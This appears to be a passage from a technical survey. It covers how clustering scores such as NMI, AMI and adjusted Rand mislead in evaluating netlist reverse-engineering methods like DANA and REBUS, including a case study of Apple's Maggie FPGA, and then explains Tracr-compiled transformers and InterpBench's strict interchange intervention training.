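If the entropies were in base 2 after all, the values in the middle column would be 0.59, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.47, and REBUS would be clearly ahead.

The closeness of the two columns doesn't show what REBUS returned, because very different groupings can have the same NMI. REBUS may well have built large groups that were partly right, and the averages can't distinguish that from a failure to group anything. Purity would have helped, since it is exactly 1 for ungrouped flip-flops and lower for large, partly wrong groups, but the paper gives only NMI. Meade and colleagues included their own simple baseline, which groups flip-flops by their control signals. On RSA it averaged 0.90, far above both columns.

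### Correcting for chance

Statisticians met this problem long before hardware researchers adopted NMI. A grouping with many small groups shares a good deal of information with any reference, even if someone assigned the elements at random. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, study how to correct for this. Their adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the amount expected by chance:

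$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(T,P) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(T)+H(P)\right) - E[I]}$$

Here $E[I]$ is the average mutual information over all ways of shuffling the elements among the groups with group sizes fixed. A perfect result still scores 1, and a result no better than a shuffle scores about 0.

When each flip-flop is in its own group, shuffling the flip-flops doesn't change the mutual information, so it always equals its expected value and AMI is exactly 0. The same holds for a single group that contains everything. The merged DES result hardly changes, because random groups of 120 would share only about 0.30 bits with the reference. Its AMI is (4 − 0.30)/(4.77 − 0.30) = 0.83.

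The Rand index has an adjusted version too, which corrects the pair counts in the same way. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, observe that both adjusted measures are very popular, that there is little guidance on when to use which, and that people often end up using both. The two idealised designs show why the choice isn't a formality:

| Design and output | Purity | NMI | AMI | Adjusted Rand index |
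|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, one group per round | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| DES, every flip-flop alone | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| DES, everything in one group | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHA-3, smaller register split in twenty | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| SHA-3, every flip-flop alone | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| SHA-3, everything in one group | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both adjusted measures give the trivial outputs a score of zero, as they should. The DES result scores higher than the SHA-3 result on AMI but lower on the adjusted Rand index. The adjusted Rand index is computed from pairs, and the number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size. The 1,600-bit state register therefore accounts for most of the pairs in SHA-3, and the method got all of those right. In DES, merging three registers nearly triples the number of pairs grouped together, and most of the pairs in the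 merged groups are wrong. On the hilbert design, the published pair counts give an adjusted Rand index of 0.21, compared with an accuracy of 0.98.

Correcting NMI for chance does not resolve every objection to it. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, argue that the standard measure has two biases. One is that it leaves out the information in the contingency table, which counts how many elements each recovered group shares with each reference group. In the extreme case, each flip-flop is left in its own group. These groups determine the reference perfectly, but only when combined with a contingency table that lists the correct register for every flip-flop and so already contains the whole answer.

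The other bias comes from dividing by a mean that includes the entropy of the method's own output, which makes the score depend on that output in ways unrelated to how informative it is. Dividing by the reference entropy alone would not be enough, because ungrouped flip-flops would then score 5.53/5.53 = 1 in the DES example. The information in the table must be subtracted first, and Jerdee and colleagues propose a measure that makes both changes. In their tests on algorithms that find communities in networks, the biases significantly affected which algorithm appeared best. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison for netlists, but the baselines above give little reason to expect netlists to be exempt.

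### What to publish with a score

An evaluation should report at least two measures that respond to different errors. Purity and AMI are a reasonable pair for words. Low purity with a fairly high AMI suggests that the method merged registers, as in DES, while high purity with a lower AMI suggests that it split them, as in SHA-3. The adjusted Rand index is also useful if a few very large registers matter most to the analyst.

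An evaluation should report the scores of trivial groupings next to the method's own. Putting every element in its own group, or all elements in one group, takes a few lines of code. Grouping by control signals is a harder and often more informative baseline, depending on the design. All flip-flops in the DES core share the same clock and control signals, so this baseline puts them in one group and gets an NMI of 0, but it did very well on RSA.

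Scores also depend on the exact definition of each measure. Some versions of NMI divide by the larger of the two entropies, which would lower the DES score from 0.84 to 0.72 for the same output. The simplest safeguard is to publish the contingency table. It is small, it reveals nothing that the reference doesn't, and anyone can use it to compute every measure in this section, as well as later measures based on the same counts.

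Finally, readers need to know the level at which the researchers scored the result. If the reference for the idealised DES design listed rounds instead of registers, the same 16 groups of 120 flip-flops would match it exactly. An evaluation could then report a purity of 0.47 and an AMI of 0.83 against registers, and 1 on both measures against rounds. For comparison, ungrouped flip-flops would score a purity of 1 and an AMI of 0 against registers. An analyst could work out from these scores that the method had separated the rounds but left the registers within each round joined.

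## What hardware methods score, and when the scores fall

Methods that group flip-flops into words have scored from 0.19 to 0.99 on NMI, on versions of what is probably the same AES core. Some methods are better than others, but scores also depend on the design, the synthesis program, the parameter settings and how much information the researchers gave the method in advance.

### Four netlists and a simple baseline

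Meade and colleagues tested three methods of their own. REWIND and REBUS both compare fan-in trees. A signal's fan-in tree consists of the gates that feed it, traced backwards to a chosen depth. The bits of one word should have similar trees. REWIND picks an ungrouped signal at random, groups it with every other ungrouped signal whose tree is similar enough, and repeats with a new signal. REBUS starts from known input words and follows their wires forwards, so it makes far fewer comparisons.

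REPCA describes each signal by a list of numbers, such as the sizes of its fan-in and fan-out at several depths and its distance from the nearest flip-flop. It reduces each list to three numbers with principal component analysis, then groups signals whose three numbers are similar.

The researchers ran REWIND and REBUS with 26 similarity thresholds between 0.75 and 1, at search depths from 2 to 6. For REPCA, which needs an expected number of words, they tried values from 200 down to 4. For comparison, they also grouped the flip-flops by control signals alone. The table gives the average NMI, shown as a range where it changed with search depth.

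| Netlist | REWIND | REBUS | REPCA | Control signals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| MSP430 | 0.41 to 0.69 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 8051 | 0.57 to 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| RSA | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The control-signal baseline has both the lowest average, on an unrolled AES core, and the highest, on RSA. All flip-flops in the AES core share the same clock and control signals, so these signals provide almost no information about words. RSA has only 16 words, and its control signals evidently correspond closely to them. Meade and colleagues suggest that their own methods did worse on RSA because a small, simple design has little repeated structure, and they recommend control signals for small netlists. One netlist is weak evidence for that advice, and the baseline averaged 0.47 on the 8051, which has only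 about twice as many flip-flops as RSA.

REBUS has the highest average on the other three netlists and depends least on its settings. However, it has the advantage of being given the input words, and its averages are close to what leaving every flip-flop ungrouped would probably score. If the published entropies use natural logarithms, leaving them ungrouped would also score higher than every REWIND and REPCA average on those netlists.

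REWIND beat REBUS on the MSP430 and the 8051 with its best combination of threshold and depth, but an analyst with an unknown chip could not have picked that combination. Searching deeper raised REWIND's average on the MSP430 from 0.41 to 0.69, while on RSA the average peaked at a depth of 3 and then fell. REPCA did best when the expected number of words was close to the true number, which an analyst would not know either. None of the values tried for AES was close to its 405 words.

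### DANA with and without expected register sizes

DANA uses only the flip-flops and the paths between them, and ignores what the gates along each path compute. It starts with every flip-flop in its own group and then applies nine kinds of step, which Albartus and colleagues call passes. Some passes merge groups that send data to the same groups, receive data from the same groups, or have the same control signals. Others split a group whose members have different neighbours. No pass may group flip-flops that have different clock or control signals, or that lie at different stages in the flow of data.

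DANA runs every sequence of two passes, which gives many groupings, and counts how often each group occurs. Among the groups with counts close to the highest, it keeps the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight, and it repeats this selection until no candidates remain. The result becomes the starting point for another round, and DANA stops when a grouping recurs. Repetition helps because DANA can use one group to find neighbouring ones. Once it has assembled a 32-bit register, the flip-flops that feed that register may all have the same successor, so a later pass can merge them.

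The user sets no thresholds, but the method has some built in, including the minimum size of eight. Both registers in the small counter-and-adder design are below that size, so the method would treat both correct groups as undesirable in its vote. Albartus and colleagues also dropped several ideas that lowered the scores on nearly all designs, and report that one kind of pass notably improved the results. If they made these choices using the same nine designs they report on, as seems likely, the published scores are somewhat higher than should be expected on new designs.

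DANA ran twice on each netlist, once without hints and once with a list of expected register sizes. The table shows the NMI for each run.

| Design | Sizes supplied (bits) | ASIC netlist | FPGA netlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 128 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| DES | 64, 56 | 0.84 → 0.98 | 0.84 → 0.98 |
| PRESENT (cipher) | 80, 64 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| RSA | 512 | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
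| SHA-3 | 1600, 1088, 512 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| edge (processor) | 33, 32, 31 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| ibex (processor) | 33, 32, 31 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| open8 (processor) | 16, 8 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| OpenTitan | 32 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.94 → 0.94 |

Without hints, DANA averages 0.88 on the ASIC netlists and 0.94 on the FPGA netlists, which is strong compared with earlier results. Meade and colleagues' AES netlist has 6,720 flip-flops, the same number as DANA's ASIC version, so the two are probably the same core. REBUS averaged 0.76 on it and DANA scored 0.86, although the two teams may have built their references differently.

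The expected sizes give away part of the answer, because a register's width is one of the things the method is supposed to find. When DANA has a list of sizes, it considers groups of those sizes before all others, however few votes they have. Albartus and colleagues argue that an analyst could get the sizes from a datasheet. This is believable for SHA-3, where the sizes match the algorithm's public parameters. One of them, 1,088 bits, cannot be a separate register in the netlist, because the 1,600-bit state register leaves only 645 flip-flops, so the researchers don't seem to have copied the sizes from the reference. For the two 32-bit processors, 32 is an obvious guess, but 31 and 33 require more detailed knowledge. Supplying the sizes made little difference for those processors.

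Knowing the register sizes helped SHA-3 the most, raising its score on the ASIC netlist from 0.67 to 0.92. But the FPGA netlist, with only one fewer flip-flop, scored 0.94 without any hint, so the choice of synthesis program mattered as much as knowing the register sizes. AES and RSA also scored much higher as FPGA netlists, so a result on one kind of netlist poorly predicts the result on the other, even for the same design.

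Size hints can help an analyst in ways that NMI doesn't measure. In OpenTitan, asking DANA to favour 31-bit registers narrowed the search for the program counter from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers. The 32-bit hint used for OpenTitan's ASIC netlist in the table slightly lowered its NMI. A wrong size could do more harm, since the vote gives priority to size.

### Larger and more varied designs

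McKendrick and colleagues provide the best test of whether DANA's scores carry over to designs its developers did not choose. They first ran DANA on designs from OpenCores, where it averaged above 0.9, and then on the larger VTR7 designs.

| Method on the VTR7 designs | Average NMI | Lowest NMI | Average purity | Lowest purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANA | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Their method without FPGA blocks | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
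| Their method with FPGA blocks | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

DANA's average NMI fell to 0.80, within the range that ungrouped flip-flops can reach on a large design. The low purity shows that DANA merged separate registers and did not simply leave flip-flops ungrouped. In the worst design, on average only 13% of a group's flip-flops came from its most common register.

The drop in DANA's scores from the OpenCores designs to VTR7 probably reflects a general weakness of grouping by neighbours. McKendrick and colleagues' method without FPGA blocks, a simplified relative of DANA, also fell, from an average above 0.9 on the OpenCores designs to 0.80 on VTR7, where its NMI was zero for one design. This makes it less likely that they ran DANA badly, although they were promoting a rival method.

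Their improvement uses the FPGA's ready-made adders, memories and multipliers, which DANA reduces to plain connections. For example, one type of adder block on Xilinx FPGAs produces four bits of a sum. If its four outputs run straight to four flip-flops, those flip-flops almost certainly belong to one word. If other logic lies in between, the program ignores the connection at this stage because it cannot determine which bits belong together. Designers often chain adder blocks to add wider numbers, and the program treats each chain as one large adder. After collecting these groups, it works backwards from the chip's outputs, grouping flip-flops by which existing groups they connect to.

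Starting from the blocks changed half of the register groups on average, including many with no direct connection to a block. It raised NMI or purity by at least 20% on twelve designs. The new NMI is 0.92, and ungrouped flip-flops would score lower than that even in a design with a million flip-flops and 32-bit words.

The gain depends on how a design uses the blocks. One design has twice as many adder blocks as registers but improved little, because many of the adders feed other adders with no register in between. The two designs with the fewest blocks per register did not improve at all. The technique therefore suits arithmetic-heavy FPGA designs. Other designs have few blocks it can use, and an ASIC netlist made of plain gates has none.

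### Grouping by position on the chip

Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues used a different clue, the position of each element on the FPGA. Their method first groups the elements at each site, a location on the device that holds a small cluster of elements. It then merges sites that are close together and contain similar logic. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one site's small graph into the other's.

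In the comparison designed to test the value of position, the average NMI was 0.74 with the best settings. A standard clustering method without position data scored 0.48, but it is a different algorithm, so the gap does not isolate the effect of position. A closer comparison used the same first stage and the same limit on edit distance but ignored the distance between sites when merging them, and the score fell to 0.63.

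Even this result is hard to interpret, because the method may have scored better mainly by grouping less. Ignoring distance lets it merge more sites. With distance ignored, restricting merging by tightening the limit on edit distance from 10 changes to 8, 5 and 3 raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.28, 0.47 and 0.63. Restoring the distance limit restricted merging further and gave 0.74. Leaving every element ungrouped would give an average of at least 0.74 on these designs.

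The researchers also synthesised one design twelve ways, with different clock speeds and optimisation goals. NMI stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 in eleven versions and fell to 0.77 in one with 23,960 elements instead of about 13,000. The published pair counts imply that leaving every element ungrouped would score at least 0.81 in the first version and at least 0.76 in the largest. The score may therefore have fallen because this baseline fell, rather than because the method had more trouble with the larger netlist.

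### Conditions that flatter the scores

The position study used the same settings for every design, which is better than tuning them for each one. But the researchers chose those settings based on scores from the same benchmarks they reported, and other settings averaged as low as 0.56. Karadağ and colleagues cite this study and the one by Meade and colleagues among those that depend on hand-tuned values. It would be fairer to choose the settings using some designs and report the scores on others.

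All the scores so far come from netlists exported directly by a synthesis program, without missing gates or wrong connections. A netlist recovered from microscope images of a chip is rarely free of these errors, because dust, uneven polishing and closely spaced wires all cause them. They could be serious for DANA, which merges groups with the same neighbours. One false wire could separate a bit from its register, and the error could spread because each round builds on the groups from the last. None of the experiments above measured this effect.

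Logic merged across module boundaries also makes modules harder to recover, but some tests leave it out. GNN-RE's test netlists had no such merging, while DANA's were flattened and optimised.

Methods that identify what a block does often start with perfectly cut-out blocks, and some also assume that the analyst knows which wire carries which input. Their scores therefore describe only one step of the work. Suppose a partitioning method cuts out 80% of the modules correctly, and an identification method names 95% of those but fails on badly cut modules. Together they name only 76% of all modules. Karadağ and colleagues point out that isolated methods are often hard to combine because their assumptions conflict or they need idealised input from the step before.

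### Which results others could reproduce

Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reproduce published results across the field. Of the 187 papers in their review, 31 reported public code or data. These made up 30 separate collections, 25 of which were still at least partly available. Only six of the 20 available programs ran without problems. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on each collection before giving up, and they did not contact its creators.

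The reviewers had a working program and a testable result for 18 papers, and they reproduced the key results of seven. That is 39% of the papers they could test and 4% of all the papers they reviewed. The 4% figure is low mostly because researchers rarely publish their materials, so it does not imply a 96% failure rate.

DANA, GNN-RE and *AppGNN* are among the eleven papers whose key results the review team could not reproduce. Christof Paar is an author of both the review and DANA, so hostility is an unlikely explanation. Most such failures came from missing materials, so they do not mean that DANA's scores are wrong. McKendrick and colleagues' average above 0.9 on OpenCores designs provides some independent support. But nobody can check the published table line by line without rebuilding the evaluation.

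### Where scores stand now

Papers use different designs, references and measures, so there is no single best score. For grouping registers, NMI above 0.9 is common on small open designs. McKendrick and colleagues reached 0.92 with FPGA blocks on the VTR7 designs, which is harder than reaching 0.92 on OpenCores.

Recent work often aims to produce complete RTL instead of a grouping, though *ReBERT* still uses a language model to group bits into words. According to *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), Gate-Breaker gives a large language model the whole netlist at once and accepts the model's RTL if it passes a simulation test made for the original design. Its developers then score the RTL by how closely its structure resembles the original. The 2026 paper's own method, LOCA, works from gates with anonymous names and assumes that the attacker has neither the test nor the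 original RTL.

*RTLREX* (2026) also has a language model guide the recovery of RTL, and has a separate program check that the result is equivalent to the netlist. These checks matter because a language model can write plausible code that does the wrong thing. But RTL with badly chosen words can pass an equivalence check, and a reasonable design that differs from the original can get a low resemblance score. Neither result can be compared directly with an NMI of 0.92, because they measure different things.

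### A chip without a reference

In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) analysed Maggie, Apple's name for a small FPGA in the iPhone 7, without having its RTL. They extracted the chip's configuration file from the phone's firmware and converted it into a netlist of 5,046 elements. The conversion left 36 wires without a source or destination. They later repaired these by hand, using what they had learned about the surrounding logic.

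Several assumptions behind the published methods did not hold for Maggie. Many methods for finding control logic rely on it forming small, separate loops, but most of Maggie's netlist is one loop of more than 5,000 gates. The team had to work through the control logic by hand. DANA sometimes merged control flip-flops into data registers, which made other registers harder to find. The team changed DANA to accept registers they had already identified by other means and leave them unchanged.

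They eventually assigned 83% of the gates to some structure. For the word-level structures outside the control logic, they worked out the bit order of 71% of the groups of connections. These figures measure coverage, and the team acknowledges that it could not check them against a ground truth. Maggie may also have been a favourable case, because it mostly processes signals, which involves a lot of regular arithmetic. When Klix and colleagues tested generalised versions of their techniques on six known designs, they proved the function of 94% of the chains of adder elements. But these proofs covered from 1% to 91% of the logic gates, with low values for processors and high ones for signal processing.

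To test whether they had extracted Maggie's netlist correctly, the researchers built a small adapter that sat between the chip and the phone's circuit board and recorded the chip's input and output signals during normal use. They then simulated the netlist with the recorded inputs and compared its outputs with the recorded ones.

The simulation also let them follow values through the chip's four multiplier units and write down the equations the units compute. They turned these equations into a Python program and also compared its outputs with the recordings. A signal-processing expert could study the program without knowing anything about the netlist. The analysis identified standard filters and a control loop that makes the phone's vibration motor follow a desired movement, along with the exact coefficients. Karadağ and colleagues later reproduced key results of the study from its published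 materials.

The match with the recordings is strong evidence for the main data path. Arithmetic depends on bit order, so a wrong order there would almost certainly have produced wrong outputs. The evidence is weaker for functions the phone did not use during the recording. The match also cannot confirm every register boundary. If the team had mistaken one 32-bit register for two 16-bit registers but combined their values correctly, the Python program would have produced the same outputs.

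## Building a transformer whose circuit is known

Researchers can build a transformer with a known circuit by compiling it from a program, without training, or by training a model to implement a circuit they chose in advance. Tracr is the best-known tool for compiling. The InterpBench collection contains models trained the second way, most of them based on circuits that Tracr compiled.

### RASP, a language for transformer programs

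Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP's operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute. A RASP program works on whole sequences. The sequence `tokens` contains the input tokens, and `indices` contains their positions. For the input "hello", `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

An elementwise operation applies a function to each element separately, as an MLP does. For example, `3 * indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] for an input of five tokens. A program uses `select` and `aggregate` to move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares two sequences and produces a selector, a table of ones and zeros that shows which positions each position draws on. `aggregate` then averages the values at those positions. If the third position selects the first two, and their values are 10 and 20,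 the third position gets 15.

Lindner and colleagues, who built Tracr, use a three-line program as their main example. At each position, it computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

### From program to weights

Tracr first turns the program into a graph, with an edge wherever one operation uses the result of another:

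```
tokens  --> is_x  ---+
                     +--> frac_prevs --> output
indices --> prevs ---+
```

It then lists the values that each sequence can contain, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length. Here, `is_x` can only be 0 or 1. For inputs of up to four tokens, `frac_prevs` has seven possible values: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1.

These lists affect how the model stores each variable in the residual stream. A categorical variable takes one dimension for each possible value, and the dimension for the current value holds a 1 while the others hold 0. A numerical variable takes a single dimension, which holds the number. Tracr treats variables as categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical. In this program `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical, because a head can easily average numbers. If `frac_prevs` were categorical, it would need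 seven dimensions instead of one.

Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categorical variables and as piecewise linear approximations of the function for numerical ones. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head, where the selector determines $W_{QK}$ and the aggregation determines $W_{OV}$.

The compiler then places these components in layers. The head that computes `frac_prevs` needs `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP that computes `is_x`. The architecture always starts with an attention layer and ends with an MLP layer, so the model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

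Finally, Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions throughout the model and writes out the weight matrices. The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, and `is_x` and `frac_prevs` take one each. The embeddings include a constant 1 and a marker for a special token that Tracr requires at the start of every input.

The special token is needed because a RASP selector may select nothing, while softmax attention weights always sum to one. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1, other positions 0 and, in a head like this one, the special token 1/2, then multiplies all the scores by 100. If the selector picks any positions, they share almost all the weight equally, and each gets $e^{50}$ times as much as the special token. If it picks none, the special token gets almost all the weight.

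The whole computation is short enough to work by hand. For the input "xacx", the model computes:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x`, written by MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head attends to | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Weight on each of them | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs`, written by the head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, for instance, the head computes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Leaving out the connections for the constant and the special token, the circuit is:

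```
token embeddings    --> MLP 1 --> value ----+

+--> head in attention layer 2 --> output
position embeddings --> query and key ------+
```

An attention head computes its attention weights from the query and key vectors, and the value is the information it moves between positions. This circuit is already known because the compiler placed every operation and can label every dimension of the residual stream.

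Lindner and colleagues restricted RASP slightly to keep the correspondence between programs and models simple. The original language lets a programmer combine two selectors with "and" or "or", but a single head cannot do this in general. If Tracr added the scores of two selectors to get "or", positions that satisfied both would score 2 and positions that satisfied only one would score 1. After multiplication by 100 and the softmax, the positions with a score of 2 would take nearly all the attention weight. A programmer can avoid this problem by building combined variables first, but that requires extra MLPs. Tracr doesn't do it automatically, partly because each selector would then no longer correspond to one head. They could still compile programs for every task in the original RASP paper.

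One common operation, `selector_width`, produces two components, an attention head and an MLP. It counts how many positions a selector picks, and sorting programs use it to find where each token should go. If the selector picks $w$ positions, the head attends equally to them and to the special token, and outputs $1/(1+w)$. The MLP then converts this to $w$.

### Compressing the residual stream

Trained networks probably don't have a separate dimension for every variable. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are almost at right angles. This causes little interference if the features are rarely active together. Earlier experiments on superposition used very simple networks of one or two layers. Lindner and colleagues wanted to study it in transformers that carry out an algorithm in several steps, and to make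 compiled models more realistic.

They therefore added an optional compression step. A single matrix $W$ projects the original $D$ dimensions down to a smaller number $d$. Each layer reads from the stream through the transpose of $W$ and writes to it through $W$. Gradient descent adjusts only $W$, leaving the compiled weights fixed. The loss has one term for the difference between the compressed and original models' final outputs and another for the differences after each layer.

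The example program lost almost no accuracy when the team reduced its 14 dimensions to 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables that matter (`is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the embedding of "x") mostly kept their own dimensions. The compressed model dropped the embeddings of the other letters, which the task doesn't need, and stored the position embeddings in overlapping directions. This overlap fits the hypothesis, because a token has only one position. The directions for `is_x` and the embedding of "x" also partly overlapped, probably because they carry nearly the same information.

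However, compression can change the algorithm. A compressed version of a sorting program reached almost perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original stores each token's target position as a categorical variable, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. The compressed model is more like a trained network, but Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth for it.

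### What is unnatural about compiled models

Besides the mostly zero weights, Gupta and colleagues point out that most activations in a compiled transformer are also zero, that it has no features in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its activation space. In the example program, the head only has to copy `is_x` into `frac_prevs`, so $W_{OV}$ needs just one non-zero entry out of 14 × 14 = 196. Compression doesn't fully solve the problem, because components that are completely zero stay in the model.

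A discovery method could do well on such a model for the wrong reason. A script that lists every component with non-zero weights would find the example's circuit without analysing any computation. Each variable also lies along its own axis of the residual stream, so someone could read the algorithm off the activations. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes to hide this, but the unused components would still be easy to spot.

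RASP also leaves out some things that language models do. Its selectors either pick a position or don't, while trained heads can spread their attention unevenly. Its programs return definite answers, while components of a language model often just raise or lower the probability of certain words. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method. They also note that a sound method could fail on compiled models because it relies on a property that only trained models have.

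### Later compilers and collections

Later work has mostly added programs and extended the approach. ALTA, a 2024 compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr, can also handle programs with loops. Test cases are in short supply because RASP is difficult to write by hand. TracrBench, which Thurnherr and Scheurer also published in 2024, addresses this shortage. It contains 121 RASP programs generated by GPT-4, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

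Other researchers work in the opposite direction, from weights to programs. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes work by Friedman and colleagues, who restricted a transformer during training so that they could convert it into a readable program. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses Tracr to generate a large set of weights paired with their programs, then trains a network on these pairs to translate weights into RASP. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted programs from small transformers trained without such restrictions.

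### Training a model to follow a circuit

Implanting a circuit falls between compiling a model and training one freely, because researchers choose the algorithm but gradient descent finds the weights. Geiger and colleagues introduced the basic method, interchange intervention training (IIT), in 2022. It requires a high-level model whose steps are known, which for most of InterpBench is a Tracr transformer. It also requires an alignment, made before training, that assigns each step to a component of the new transformer.

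An interchange intervention is an ablation that takes the replacement value from a run on a different input, called the source. The input that the model is processing is the base. For example, one InterpBench program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are opening brackets, minus the fraction that are closing brackets. The values at the third position might be:

| Run | Opening fraction | Closing fraction | Output |
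|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "(()" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Source: ")))" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Base, with the opening fraction from the source | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

Suppose one head in the transformer should compute the opening fraction. Replacing its activation on the base with its activation on the source should also make the transformer output −1/3. This isn't the correct answer for either input, so training a model only to give correct answers wouldn't specifically teach it to produce −1/3 after the swap. Training on many such swaps pushes the chosen head to hold the opening fraction and the rest of the model to use it as the program does.

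However, IIT only swaps components that are in the intended circuit, so it can miss the effects of components outside it. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a high-level model that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three nodes, one of which is in the circuit. In an example with invented values, the circuit node outputs $3x$, the other two output $x$ and $2 - x$, and the network adds all three, so its answer is always correct. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the circuit node gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which matches the high-level model's output for 5, so IIT would not detect a problem. But swapping only the node that outputs $x$, which is outside the circuit, changes the output from 5 to 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

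That node affects the output even though the reference leaves it out. A discovery method that reported the node would be right about the network, but the benchmark would count it as an error. The intended circuit can therefore serve as ground truth only if components outside it have no effect.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed for InterpBench, also swaps components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. Let $H$ be the high-level model and $T$ the transformer, $b$ the base and $s$ the source, and $y_b$ the correct output for the base. Write $M[b, V \leftarrow s]$ for the output of model $M$ on $b$ when component $V$ takes its activation from $s$. If $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the transformer aligned with $V$, and $U$ is a component outside the circuit, the three loss terms are

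$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{IIT}} &= \text{Loss}\big(H[b, V \leftarrow s],\; T[b, \Pi(V) \leftarrow s]\big)\\
L_{\text{strict}} &= \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; T[b, U \leftarrow s]\big)\\
L_{\text{behaviour}} &= \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; T[b]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The last term measures whether the transformer still gives the right answer when nothing is swapped. The loss is cross-entropy for tasks with a fixed set of answers and squared error for tasks with a numerical answer.

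For each pair of inputs, the original algorithm picks a random $V$ and a random $U$ and updates the transformer's weights three times, once for each term. The researchers gave the first and last terms a weight of 1 and the strictness term a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In tests on a few tasks, components outside the circuit affected the output when the strictness weight was too low, and the transformer followed the circuit less closely when it was too high.

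Swapping outside components one at a time allows backup behaviour. For example, two outside heads might hold the same information, so either could take over when training disturbs the other. For the 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped outside components in the same run, each with a probability of one half. They also summed the three terms into a single loss, which made training more stable.

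### Checking that the model follows the circuit

The team trained the 16 main models until they scored 100% on two tests, using separate validation inputs. In the first, the transformer had to match the high-level model's output whenever the same step was swapped in both. In the second, its output had to stay the same whenever a component outside the circuit was swapped. Nearly all of the later models' scores were above 99.9%.

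These tests use the same kind of intervention as the training, so passing them is weak evidence about other interventions. The team therefore also measured each node's effect using mean and zero ablation as well as swaps. A node's effect is the share of cases in which the output is wrong after the node is ablated. For numerical tasks, they counted an output as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. The table shows the range of effects in four models, chosen here because they behave differently. The last column gives accuracy when mean ablation replaces everything outside the circuit at once.

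| Task | Nodes | Swap | Mean | Zero | Accuracy with circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraction of "x" | in circuit | 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0% |
| | outside | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.43 | |
| Opening minus closing brackets | in circuit | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 53% |
| | outside | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.00 | |
| Spam detection | in circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 | 100% |
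| | outside | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.10 | |
| Copying the input | in circuit | 0 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.79 | 0.35 | 63% |
| | outside | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 | |

Swaps and mean ablation separate the circuit well from the other nodes in most of the 16 models. The highest effect of any node outside the circuit is 0.09, in the running-fraction model. Models trained with plain IIT did much worse, and some of their outside nodes had large effects. The strictness term therefore seems to work as Gupta and colleagues intended.

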